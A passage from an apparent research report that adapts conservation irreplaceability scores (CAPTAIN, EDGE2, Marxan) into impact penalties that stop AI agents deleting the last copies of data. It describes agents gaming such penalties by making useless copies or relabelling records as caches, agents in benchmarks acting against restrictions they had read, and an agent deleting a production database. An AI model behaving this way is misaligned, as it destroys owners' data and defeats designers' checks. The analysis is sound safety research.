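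This leads to more approval requests than necessary, and the requests look alike. The laboratory robot's user would have to approve each tube of salt solution, and after so many similar requests might approve the one about the frog without reading it.

Exact copies are a partial exception. If a disk holds five copies of a manuscript, the user can restore any deleted copy from one of the others, so the first four deletions could count as R1 and the last as R4. This rates losing the last copy as worse than losing any of the others, which relative reachability doesn't do when each combination of copies is a separate state. However, the rating doesn't rise until the last copy is deleted, so going from two copies to one is R1, just like going from five to four.

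It can also fail completely if the agent asks to delete all five at once. If the software judges each deletion by what is on the disk at that moment, four other copies exist every time, so it rates all five deletions R1 and the manuscript is lost. To prevent this, the software would have to judge the deletions together and know that the five files are copies of the same thing.

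## An impact penalty weighted by irreplaceability: a worked example

The penalty in this section is original to this report, and nobody has tried it on a real agent. It starts from the general formula of Krakovna and colleagues, who weighted every source of value equally, but sets the weights by irreplaceability. The nearest precedent is a program that learns which land to protect.

### CAPTAIN: a reward for species that survive

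Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained a reinforcement learning agent called CAPTAIN to choose protected areas. It trains in a simulated landscape where species spread and die while human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, it can spend part of a limited budget to protect a block of land. Protection removes most of the human disturbance there but does not affect the climate.

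The agent's reward is the total value of the species that avoid extinction. If every species has the same value, the agent learns to save as many species as it can. A species can lose nine of its ten populations without lowering this reward, as long as the tenth survives. The reward therefore resembles the goal "at least one copy exists", which penalizes an agent only for deleting the last copy of a file.

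The choice of reward made a large difference. An agent rewarded for the area it protected bought the cheapest land. It protected 27.6% more land than an agent choosing at random, but 13.6% more species died out. A penalty based on the number of gigabytes deleted could go wrong in the same way.

An agent that surveyed the landscape at every step also protected 26% more species than random choice. The gain was 24.9% when the surveys recorded only which species were present, with the sort of errors volunteers make, and 20% when the agent had a single perfect survey from the start. This suggests that, for an agent that deletes files, a rough inventory kept up to date may be more useful than a perfect one that is never updated.

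Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the program that searches for low-cost sets of sites, in 250 simulations. When both programs chose all the protected land at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of the simulations, and the average improvement in preventing species loss was 9.2%. When they chose one block at a time, CAPTAIN did better in 77.2%, and the average improvement was 18.5%. The researchers then used real data on 1,517 tree species in Madagascar to try to protect a tenth of every species' range on at most a tenth of the land. CAPTAIN succeeded in 68% of its runs and Marxan in no more than 2%.

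Marxan was at some disadvantage in these tests because the researchers had to adapt it to a fixed budget. Its random search also only approximates the best answer. A reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* explains that exact methods, such as those in prioritizr, can now find the best answer to problems of this size. A comparison with prioritizr would have been a harder test.

The latest version plans the restoration of damaged land. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for storing carbon, helping species and keeping costs down. The reward for helping species depends on how much of each species' population lives on restored land, weighted by how threatened the species is. The weights are 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64, from species of least concern to critically endangered ones.

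In simulations, an agent rewarded for carbon but not for species increased stored carbon by 24% and reduced the extinction risk of 30% of species. An agent rewarded for species but not for carbon increased stored carbon by about 11%. Shifting only a fifth of the carbon weight to species raised the share of species with reduced risk to more than 70%. Giving species some weight mattered much more than the exact amount.

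CAPTAIN's weights measure how threatened a species is, not whether a particular place has substitutes. CAPTAIN can only protect or restore land, so it never has to decide whether something is worth destroying.

A further proposal, from Silvestro, Goria and colleagues in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, is to add local people's preferences to the reward. They suggest that the agent should improve the plan most for the group it serves worst, because the average outcome can be good even when one group loses its livelihood. Similarly, if different people own the files, a penalty that adds up losses can be small even when one person loses a lot.

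### Scoring the deletion of a file

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and earns a reward of 1 for each gigabyte it frees. The disk holds some caches and five copies of a company's records, each of 10 gigabytes. The designer sets a target of 0 for caches and 2 for copies of the records.

Each copy counts as a separate source of value, so the weight has to account for the copies that remain. The weight is alpha, the amount at stake divided by the surplus over the target and capped at 1. For each deletion, the agent receives

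$$\text{gigabytes freed} - \beta \cdot \alpha$$

where β, as before, sets the strength of the penalty. It is 24 in this example, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

Deleting a cache should add no penalty, but dividing by the surplus would give the last cache a score of 1, because the surplus would be one cache. Bush and colleagues avoid this by setting alpha to 0 whenever the target is 0, and the same rule works here.

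For the records, the score rises as copies disappear. This already improves on relative reachability, which can penalize the loss of the last copy least when every combination of copies has equal weight. The table also shows a repaired score, explained below.

| Copies before the deletion | Surplus over the target | Alpha | Repaired score | Is the target still met afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
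| 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

Under the original formula, the third deletion scores 1 even though it leaves the two copies the designer asked for. The fourth, which breaches that target, also scores 1. If both free the same amount of space, no value of β will allow the third and prevent the fourth. With β at 24, an agent that earns less than 24 per deleted copy makes neither deletion, and one that earns more makes both.

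This hardly matters for land, because losing a site rarely leaves exactly the target number of hectares. But copies come in whole numbers, so an agent deleting them one by one will always reach the exact target before going below it.

Adding 1 to the surplus solves the problem:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\text{copies} - \text{target} + 1}$$

The denominator is now the number of deletions it would take to breach the target. With five copies and a target of two, the fourth deletion would do so, so the first one scores 1/4. A score of 1 now means that the deletion itself breaches the target. (The repair suits only things that people count one by one. Adding 1 to a surplus of land would give different scores in hectares and square metres.)

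With the repaired scores, the penalties for the first four deletions are 6, 8, 12 and 24. An agent that earns 10 for each copy it deletes will delete two and keep three. If space is short and the designer raises the reward to 15 per deletion, the agent will delete three and keep two.

Deleting the last copy still needs a rule, because the target is already unreachable and the denominator is 0. By default, as in Baisero's software, this deletion scores 1. The penalty is then no larger than for deleting the copy before it, although the loss is much worse. The designer could add a second target of one copy, with a larger weight. A better solution is to allow for the chance that copies fail.

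### Deleting several copies at once

Another flaw in the original formula is that the penalty for deleting several copies depends on whether the agent deletes them with one command or separately. Deleting three of the five copies at once puts three copies at stake out of a surplus of three, so the command scores 1. Deleting the same three one at a time scores 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 11/6, which is almost twice the penalty for the same loss.

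The cap makes this worse. With five copies at stake and a surplus of three, the score would be 5/3, but the cap reduces it to 1, so the penalty for deleting everything is no larger than the penalty for deleting three copies. Removing the cap would raise the penalty from 24 to 40, which is still not enough to outweigh the 50 the agent would earn for freeing the space.

Adding 1 to the surplus does not fix this either. Three copies at once would score 3/4, compared with 13/12 one at a time. The designer has to charge a command for every single deletion it contains, as if the agent had carried them out in sequence:

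$$\text{score of a command} = \sum_{m} \frac{1}{m - \text{target} + 1}$$

Here *m* is the number of copies before each deletion, and any deletion that starts with fewer copies than the target scores 1. The next table compares the two ways of penalizing a single command when deleting each copy frees 10 gigabytes.

| Copies deleted by one command | Reward | Penalty using alpha for the whole command | Net gain | Penalty adding up the repaired scores | Net gain |
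|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 50 | −10 |
| 5 | 50 | 24 | 26 | 74 | −24 |

When alpha applies to the whole command, the agent does best by wiping out the records in one go. When the repaired scores are added up instead, it does best by deleting two copies and gains nothing by combining or splitting commands.

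The sum has its own drawback, which is easiest to see with many copies. If the target is one, the repaired score is 1 divided by the number of copies. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) uses the same fraction to measure how much of an AI's identity each running copy carries. The simple version of that measure divides credit for a piece of information equally among everything that carries it.

Hendrycks imagines a warehouse with the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 of them leaves the play intact, but shredding the last one destroys it. Summing the repaired scores wrongly gives the first 999 copies the larger penalty, about 6.5 in total against 1 for the last, because the many small scores for the early deletions add up. Even in the example with five copies, the three deletions that stay within the target have a slightly higher total score than the one that breaches it.

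### Allowing for copies that fail

A spare copy is useful because the other copies might fail. One copy would be enough if copies never failed, but five might be too few if they failed often, so counting the copies doesn't show whether there are enough.

Conservationists face a similar question when they decide which species to save. They can draw the history of life as a family tree in which branch lengths represent spans of evolution. A species with no close relatives has a long branch to itself, and that history disappears if the species dies out. The original EDGE score of 2007 combined this distinctiveness with the risk of extinction. To measure distinctiveness, it divided the length of each shared branch equally among the living species descended from it.

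Equal shares ignore how likely the relatives are to survive. Gumbs, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *The EDGE2 protocol*, therefore give a species credit for a shared branch according to the chance that all its relatives on that branch die out:

$$\text{ED2}_i = L_i + \sum_j L_{i,j} \prod_{k \neq i} p_k$$

*L* with a single subscript is the length of the branch that species *i* has to itself. The sum covers each older branch that *i* shares with other species, and the product multiplies the extinction probabilities *p* of all the other species descended from that branch.

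The Indian pangolin shares a branch with three close relatives, all critically endangered. EDGE2 gives each relative a 97% chance of extinction, so the chance that all three die out is 0.97³, or 91%. The Indian pangolin therefore gets credit for 91% of that branch, compared with 25% if the four species shared it equally. If all three relatives were in the safest category, with a 6% chance each, its credit would be 0.02%. Long-beaked echidnas lost credit under EDGE2 because their short-beaked relative is not in great danger. *Hong Kong orchids on the EDGE* applies the same formula to plants.

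*Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) notes that this part of the score leaves out the species' own risk. EDGE2 then multiplies the result by the species' own chance of extinction, because protecting a species that is already safe achieves little. For a deletion, the multiplier should instead be the chance that the copy would have survived, because deleting a copy that was about to fail does little harm.

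For a record, the shared branch is its content and the relatives are the other copies. The penalty for a deletion becomes

$$W \,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})$$

where *P* is the chance that every copy is lost and *W* is the penalty for certain loss. Suppose that *W* is 10,000 and that each copy has a 1% chance of failing in the coming year, independently of the others.

| Copies before the deletion | Chance of total loss after it | Penalty |
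|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 | Certain | 9,900 |

An agent that earns 10 for each copy it deletes will delete three and keep two. The number it keeps follows from the failure rate, the reward and *W*, not from a target set by the designer. If each copy had a 10% chance of failing, the agent would keep three.

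This version also removes the earlier flaws. The penalty depends only on the risk before and after, so a command that deletes three copies gets the same total penalty as three commands that delete one each. If the copies of *Hamlet* each had a 1% chance of being lost, the penalty would be 1% of *W* for shredding the first 999 and 99% of *W* for shredding the last.

Alpha has no place in this formula, because the chance of total loss already accounts for the other copies.

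### When copies fail together

The 1 in 10,000 in the table assumes that the two remaining copies fail independently. If both are on the volume that the agent deletes, as PocketOS's recent backups were, total loss is nearly certain, though the hosting company may have another copy. The penalty for deleting the database is then close to 10,000 instead of 1, even with the same number of backups. The designer therefore needs the chance that each copy fails if this command runs, not its failure rate in an ordinary year.

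Copies on different volumes can still share a weakness, such as a common password or an unpaid bill. Suppose half of each copy's 1% risk comes from a shared cause that would destroy both. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 200, or 50 times what it would be if they failed independently.

The mathematics behind EDGE2 has the same limitation. *Hedging our bets* (2007), which introduced EDGE2's distinctiveness index, assumes that species die out independently. *Markovian log-supermodularity, and its applications in phylogenetics* (2008) calls this unrealistic in most settings, because related species often share traits that put them at risk. It proves that, under a model of such shared traits, the evolutionary history expected to survive is never greater than if the same species died out independently. *Trait-dependent extinction leads to greater expected biodiversity loss* (2009) extends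 the analysis to species with several such traits.

Some failures also go unnoticed at first. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* models these latent faults, as well as faults that are correlated between copies. A backup that nobody has tried to open may have been unreadable for months, so its failure rate should be higher than that of a backup someone restored last week.

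Few designers will know these rates precisely. EDGE2 has the same problem, since there is little consensus on how to turn a threat category into a probability. It assigns 97% to the most threatened category and halves the figure for each safer one, so that different teams can compare their results. It also repeats the calculation with up to 1,000 sets of plausible values. A company could likewise set standard rates for a few kinds of backup, then check whether the agent's choices change when the rates do.

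### Making copies to lower the penalty

An agent that receives a smaller penalty for deleting a copy when more copies exist has a reason to make copies, which is often what the designer wants. If two copies remain, the penalty for deleting one is 99. If the agent first saves a third copy with an independent service, the penalty falls to 1. The backup takes the agent some time, but the company still has two good copies after the deletion.

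But the agent can gain by making useless copies. Suppose the penalty adds up the repaired scores, and the agent puts three more copies in a temporary folder on another disk that the computer empties whenever it restarts. There are now eight copies. Deleting the five originals scores 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3, or about 1.09, which gives a penalty of 26. The agent earns 50 for the space, so it gains 24, four times as much as it could without the extra copies. The next restart deletes the three remaining copies, and the records are lost.

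The version based on failure rates prevents this if the rates are right. A copy that will vanish at the next restart has a 100% chance of failing, so it does not lower the penalty. The same goes for a copy on the volume about to be deleted, a damaged copy, or an encrypted copy that nobody else can open.

The agent should not set those rates itself, because optimistic rates would lower its penalty. Separate software could open each new copy, compare it with the original and look up where it is stored. A copy should count as certain to fail until it has passed these checks.

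Rewarding the agent for each copy it makes, to mirror the penalty, would be a mistake with the repaired scores, because the total reward would have no upper limit. A sixth copy would earn 1/5, a seventh 1/6, and so on. With β at 24, a hundred extra copies on another disk would earn about 75, more than the agent could earn by clearing all the records from the first disk. Rewards based on the risk of total loss would be safer. Five good copies leave almost none of that risk to remove, so all further copies together could earn only a millionth of a point.

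The agent could also change how the software classifies a file. Caches have a target of 0, so if the software identifies caches by their folder, the agent could move the records into that folder and delete them without penalty. The software should therefore classify files before the agent starts work and keep each label attached to the file's contents when the file moves.

### A large reward can still buy the last copy

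Even with the right failure rates, the penalty for deleting the last copy is only 9,900. Suppose the full disk is about to stop a payment system, and keeping the system running is worth 20,000 to the agent. If the last copy is the only thing left to delete, the agent deletes it for a net gain of 10,100.

Raising *W* would only increase the reward needed to outweigh the penalty, and would also start to protect spare copies that nobody needs. With *W* at a million, the penalty for going from three copies to two is 99, so an agent that gets a reward of 10 per copy keeps three even if the designer is content with two.

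Research on training neural networks has found similar problems. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains that a smooth penalty generally becomes equivalent to a hard limit only as the penalty's strength approaches infinity. Some penalties with a sharp corner can be equivalent at a finite strength, but only under extra conditions. In practice, strong penalties can make an agent too cautious.

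Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In their simplest example, the designer wants to keep a quantity at or below a limit between 0 and 1. Performance improves as the quantity rises, so the best allowed value is the limit itself. If the penalty's strength is below 1, the quantity goes to 1 and breaks the limit, but if the strength is above 1, the quantity drops to 0 and performance is needlessly sacrificed. No strength produces the level the designer wanted. The original alpha has a similar fault, since no β both allows the third deletion and prevents the fourth.

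They also argue that a rule makes accountability easier than a penalty does. Anyone can check whether a system kept two copies, and changing the rule to one copy is a visible decision. Lowering β from 24 to 12 may have the same effect but look like routine tuning. However, Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences people are willing to trade against other things. The number of spare copies is such a preference, but keeping at least one copy may not be.

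Krakovna and colleagues reject a general ban on irreversible changes but accept that hard limits work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. A measure of irreplaceability can provide that precision, because designers can use it to forbid deleting the last usable copies without forbidding deletion in general.

With the repaired scores, the rule blocks any command that includes a deletion with a score of 1, so it stops the agent exactly when a command would breach the target. With the original alpha, the same rule would also block the third deletion, even though that deletion leaves the two copies the designer wanted.

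A designer who has failure rates could block any command that leaves more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of total loss. Two independent copies are within this limit. A single copy exceeds it, and so do two copies that share half their risk, because their chance of total loss is 1 in 200. In that last case, the agent would have to keep or make a third copy. The limit applies to the total risk after the command rather than the increase, so the agent cannot get around it through a series of small deletions.

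The penalty is still useful below the limit, where it discourages the agent from deleting spare copies for little benefit. But if the penalty and the ban on deleting the last copy use the same inventory, one error can make both fail. If the inventory lists a backup on a separate volume but the backup is actually on the volume being deleted, the penalty will be far too low and the ban will not apply. The ban therefore depends on a reliable check that another copy exists. For records worth this much, that check should include restoring the backup before the agent deletes anything.

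## What the cases share, and where ecological assumptions fail for AI agents

The conservation measures, laws, penalties and checks differ in what they treat as a loss, what they accept as a substitute and whether they penalize the loss or forbid it.

| Case | What counts as a loss | What counts as a substitute | Who sets the targets | Price or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve planning | A site's features disappear | Other sites with the same features | Planners | Neither; the score ranks land for protection |
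| Simulated land market | A species loses habitat | Its other habitat, including land that farmers could restore | The regulator | Both |
| New South Wales | Extinction becomes more likely | Credits, or a payment to the state fund | The state | Both, with an exemption for major projects |
| England | A listed habitat is damaged | Nothing | The government | Prohibition with exceptions |
| Relative reachability | A state becomes harder to reach | Nothing, unless the designer describes two situations as one state | Nobody; every state counts equally | Price |
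| Attainable utility preservation | The agent's ability to pursue a goal changes | Anything else that serves the goal | The designer, by choosing goals | Price |
| PocketOS and Baude's notes | The owner can't get the data | Any copy the deletion left intact | Nobody | Neither |
| Reversibility Classes | The user can't restore the earlier state | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost | Whoever labels the tools | Prohibition without approval |
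| Penalty weighted by irreplaceability | All copies are more likely to be lost | Copies that would survive the command | The designer | Both |

An agent working on a company's computers can rely on few of the things that reserve planners can usually take for granted, such as a list of features and a map of what remains.

### Things nobody listed

Anything missing from a planner's list of features has a weight of zero, as plants and insects do on the global map of irreplaceable land. The problem is worse for an AI agent because it may encounter things its designer never thought of, such as the only settings file for a laboratory instrument.

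*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing agents' side effects much as an insurer would. It counts only changes to things a contract designates, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. Both sides therefore know what they are paying for, but there is no charge when the agent damages something the contract omits.

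The obvious fix is to reverse the default, so that the agent leaves unlisted things alone until someone gives permission. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh showed how an agent could do this without asking about everything. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest path would dirty a clean carpet. The robot treats the carpet as off limits unless the user says otherwise. It doesn't ask about objects that no good plan would disturb, and it asks about a few of the others.

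The robot chooses the question that minimizes how much it could miss out on in the worst case. As an invented example, suppose the safe route is worth 5, crossing the carpet 10 and moving a box 8, and the robot may ask about only the carpet or the box. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the user forbids moving it but would have allowed crossing the carpet, so the robot misses out on 5. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only moving the box, so the robot misses out on 3. It therefore asks about the carpet.

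Sometimes every plan has a side effect that nobody has approved. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Both methods treat the user's wishes as uncertain, but the first assumes that the robot's model of the world is complete. The robot knows that the carpet exists and that crossing it will leave dirt. But if its model doesn't include the user's cat, it can't ask whether the cat may escape through an open door.

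Language models can supply facts about cats and many other subjects, but they often fail to request facts they are missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and let the models request them. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to identify and request the missing facts, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, its rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

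Most of the gaps in the database tasks became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A user who only answered a list of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

These models date from early 2026, and the missing facts concerned the task itself, not its side effects. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 110 ordinary office requests that could lead to harm. The safest, GPT-6 Astra, did something unsafe in at least one of five attempts on 27.3% of the tasks. The other three models did so on 62.7% to 90.9%. Li and colleagues selected tasks that an earlier model usually failed, so these rates don't apply to office work in general.

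GPT-6 Astra failed 30 tasks. In 15 of them, it found a record stating the restriction and acted against it anyway. It failed to find the evidence it needed in only one. A longer list of protected things would not have helped much in those 15 cases, because the agent had already read the restriction.

Other tests of unstated limits had similar results. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Kovalenko and Redchych found that none of their small trained models learned to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact.

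So the planners' assumption fails, and caution about unlisted things only partly makes up for this. That caution works best when separate software enforces it, because an agent that has to recognise the limit itself may miss or ignore it.

### Copies nobody has mapped

To calculate alpha, a planner needs to know how much of a feature exists, and a vegetation map may provide a good estimate. An AI agent sees only the disks and accounts it can open, so it may miss copies that the owner keeps on a disconnected drive or with a service the agent doesn't know about.

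Overlooking a copy does little harm because it only makes the agent more careful. If a company has five copies of a record and wants to keep at least one, but the agent can find only two, the repaired score for deleting one is 1/2 instead of 1/5.

Counting too many copies is more dangerous. If the agent finds three files with the same name, it may score deleting the newest at 1/3. If the other two are old drafts, the correct score is 1. Some tasks in *BARC-Bench* test for this mistake with a user who describes two documents as duplicates although they record different decisions.

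A computer can compare two files exactly in a moment, whereas an ecologist may need a season of fieldwork to compare two marshes. The file comparison reveals any difference, but not whether the difference matters. If the agent counts only copies that software has opened and compared, it doesn't need a complete map.

### Juukan Gorge and the limits of substitution

On 24 May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed two caves at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia. The caves were sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, who had occupied them for at least 46,000 years. A planner could have scored the caves like any other site. If the region had 20 such caves and the target was ten, each would have an alpha of only 0.1.

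Mortimer, in *On Commodifying What Is Irreplaceable*, explains what is wrong with treating the caves this way. People value something as exchangeable if they would give it up for something else, even if only at a very high price. They value it as irreplaceable if they would not exchange it for anything. A jeweller whose ring is stolen is content with the insurance money. A married couple might sell their rings for an enormous sum even though they would miss them, while another couple would never consider selling.

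Mortimer suggests that people first settle which options are open to them and only then compare the value of those options. For the second couple, selling the rings was never among the options. He rejects the alternative explanation that the rings have infinite value for them, because psychologists found that people asked to price such things were often confused or outraged, and infinite value would not explain that reaction.

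A prohibition is much closer than an impact penalty to what these people mean by irreplaceable, because it removes an option before the agent compares its choices, while a penalty only counts against the option during that comparison.

On this account, whether something is irreplaceable depends on who values it and how. Two caves of the same age can therefore differ in whether they are irreplaceable, and a survey of the rock would not reveal the difference. The drawback is that people could claim almost anything as irreplaceable, so Mortimer limits the duty to avoid such losses. Companies should avoid them where they can, but another moral duty or severe hardship for other people may justify an exception.

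In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau asks whether an exact duplicate can adequately replace the original. He imagines that a close friend moves to a distant planet forever and an exact copy takes over her life here. Most people would find this disturbing, even though the copy has every quality they liked in their friend. He argues that the original has "unique value", which comes from its history and its relations to people. A parent may treasure a child's crude drawing for the same reason.

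A thing's history doesn't always make it irreplaceable. Grau gives the example of Jimi Hendrix's guitars. One fan may care only about the guitar Hendrix played at Woodstock, while another would be happy with any guitar he owned. For the second fan, the guitars are a stock with substitutes, and a planner could calculate an alpha for each. For the first, the Woodstock guitar is a feature with one member, and its alpha is 1 if the target is one.

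A designer can treat any unique object this way, but someone has to identify it. Two copies of one digital photograph are usually interchangeable, but two different photographs of the same grandmother are not, even if they are in the same folder. A robot clearing a house should not throw away a paper print with her handwriting on the back just because a scan exists.

An agent that controls machinery should have a separate rule against harming people that doesn't depend on how many there are. If "human being" were a feature in the penalty, each person's alpha would be close to zero, because billions of others exist. A designer could raise each alpha to 1 by setting the target at everyone alive, but a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for a death.

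The assumption that members of a type are interchangeable fails for sacred sites, keepsakes and people. For objects, designers can fix this by giving each one its own target or forbidding its loss, once someone has said which objects matter.

### A leak uses nothing up

In conservation, a loss means that less of something remains, but an agent can also do serious harm without reducing the amount of anything. One task in *BARC-Bench* is to arrange meetings about an employee's departure before the rest of the company knows. If the agent puts the reason in a shared calendar invitation, everyone finds out. This deletes no files, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that a backup can't undo a disclosure.

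The penalty for losing copies gets this case backwards because it counts a leaked copy as a backup. Suppose a company has two copies of a confidential record, each with a 1% chance of failing, and the agent emails a third copy, equally likely to fail, to an outsider. The penalty for deleting one of the company's copies then falls from 99 to 1.

Relative reachability handles this case better because it penalizes the leak: once the outsider has read the record, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the outsider doesn't know its contents. With equal weights, however, the penalty does little to distinguish the disclosures that matter from those that don't. The harm depends on who learns the secret and what they do with it. The employee's manager may need to know about the departure, while a customer has no reason to.

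A feature that counts how many colleagues don't know has the same weakness. The legal idea of contextual integrity, which Li and colleagues cite, fits better. Under this idea, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the social setting. In practice, this calls for a rule about who may receive what information.

Current agents have more trouble keeping to such limits than to limits on files. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model did nothing unsafe in five attempts, counting only requests that the agent could safely carry out as asked.

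| Model | File tasks (28) | Communication tasks (61) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.4% | 4.9% |

The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. Still, all four models did worse on communication, where irreplaceability helps least. No choice of target will fix this, because the number of remaining copies is the wrong thing to measure.

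### Many agents sharing one surplus

Forests usually change slowly enough for planners to update their scores, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies ways that working with agents goes wrong, notes that users may regain control only after the consequential actions are complete.

The main difficulty is that an agent may read a score, spend several minutes on other reasoning, and then act after other agents have made the score out of date. Speed matters less, since a computer can recalculate a score faster than an agent can delete a file.

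*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example of this on a cluster of computers running several services. One agent listed the services using a faulty version of a program, then repaired them. Meanwhile, a second agent was preparing a test copy of one of those services. It read the service's version before the repair and created the copy after the first agent had made its list. Both agents reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty version.

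Agents without coordination passed 13% of trials in ten sets of tasks where they were likely to interfere with one another. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a simpler test in which four agents wrote to the same item at once and silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials.

The same thing can happen to a surplus. Suppose a company has five copies of its records and a target of two. Five agents each need to free some space, and all check the inventory while it still lists five. With the repaired score, each agent expects a penalty of 6 and a reward of 10, so each deletes a different copy, leaving none.

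The records are gone, and the agents' penalties add up to 30. One agent making the same deletions in sequence would have received a penalty of 74. The ban on deletions with a score of 1 never applied, because each agent calculated a score of 1/4. The version based on failure rates does even worse, giving each agent a penalty of 0.0001 although together they caused a loss that the designer valued at 10,000.

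Ecologists call this a cumulative effect, the impact of an action when added to other past, present and foreseeable impacts. *Addressing Potential Cumulative Impacts of Development on Threatened Species* (Vanderduys, Reside and colleagues, 2016) compared the range of the black-throated finch, an endangered bird in Queensland, with the areas where companies held mining and exploration rights. It found that the projects could seriously threaten the bird if many of them went ahead. Authorities often approve such projects one at a time without sufficiently examining their combined effect.

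*Great Apes and Biodiversity Offset Projects in Africa* recommends assessing the combined effect before designing offsets. In Australia's Daly catchment, the Northern Territory government went further and set shared limits on clearing. *Uncertainties around the Implementation of a Clearing-Control Policy in a Unique Catchment* describes caps for features mapped at several scales. Together, landowners can clear no more than 20% of the whole catchment, and once they reach the cap for any feature, nobody can clear more of it. Only 5.4% of the catchment had been cleared when the paper appeared, so the government had set the limits well before they were needed.

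Agents could share a limit through a counter that handles one request at a time. Before deleting a copy, an agent would request one unit of the surplus. With five copies and a target of two, the first three requests would succeed and any further requests would fail. Each request takes only a moment. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues found that when agents locked everything they used until they finished their work, they were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another.

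A counter favours whichever agent asks first, even if another has a better reason to delete. It also works only if every agent has to use it, including those of other companies with access to the same data.

Some harms arise only from a combination of actions, with no surplus to count. In 2020, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* noted that research on side effects had covered only the actions of a single agent. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the example of warehouse robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no trouble, but several block the way for people.

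Their method uses a central monitor that calculates the penalty for the robots' combined plans and divides it according to blame. A robot's blame depends on how much it could have lowered the penalty by itself, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. Suppose the penalty is 10, the highest possible. If one robot could have reduced it to 2 and the other only to 8, the formula gives the first a penalty of 6 and the second 4.

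This gives the robots a reason to change their plans before they block the corridor. But the monitor covers only harms specified in advance, and the robots prioritize finishing their tasks over avoiding those harms. That priority may be acceptable when the harm is a blocked corridor, but it would be wrong when the harm is losing the last copy of a record.

The assumption that scores stay current therefore fails for agents, and it often fails in ecology too. Shared limits are a good fix when the loss comes from a stock that people can count.

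### When the agent gains from a low score

Unlike a planner, a developer has a reason to make a site look replaceable, because a lower irreplaceability score makes it cheaper to build there. The agent is in the developer's position, since a lower score increases its reward.

Training makes this more likely to matter. If an agent gets a higher reward whenever its penalty falls, training can reinforce any trick that lowers the penalty, such as filling a temporary folder with useless copies. This can happen even if the designer didn't anticipate the trick and the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A model that never trained on the penalty may still look for a way around a rule that stops it from finishing its task.

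Even asking for help can go wrong if designers reward it badly. An agent that earned points for every useful question could ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues guard against this by combining two measures, the share of gaps that the agent asks about and the share of its questions that are relevant:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

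Recall is the share of gaps the agent finds, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its combined score is 14.5%. A smaller model trained with a reward based on this score asked better questions and completed more tasks.

That score depends on a list of gaps that people prepared for each task. A designer who doesn't know what an agent will come across has no such list, and the useful questions about side effects are often ones nobody anticipated.

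Keeping the scoring away from the agent only partly solves the problem, because the agent can still change the files and folders that the scoring software examines.

### Who sets the targets

Conservation targets usually come from a government or planning agency, and other people can see them and object. An agent's targets may come only from the developer who chose its default settings and the user who typed the request. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a single user decides what the robot may change.

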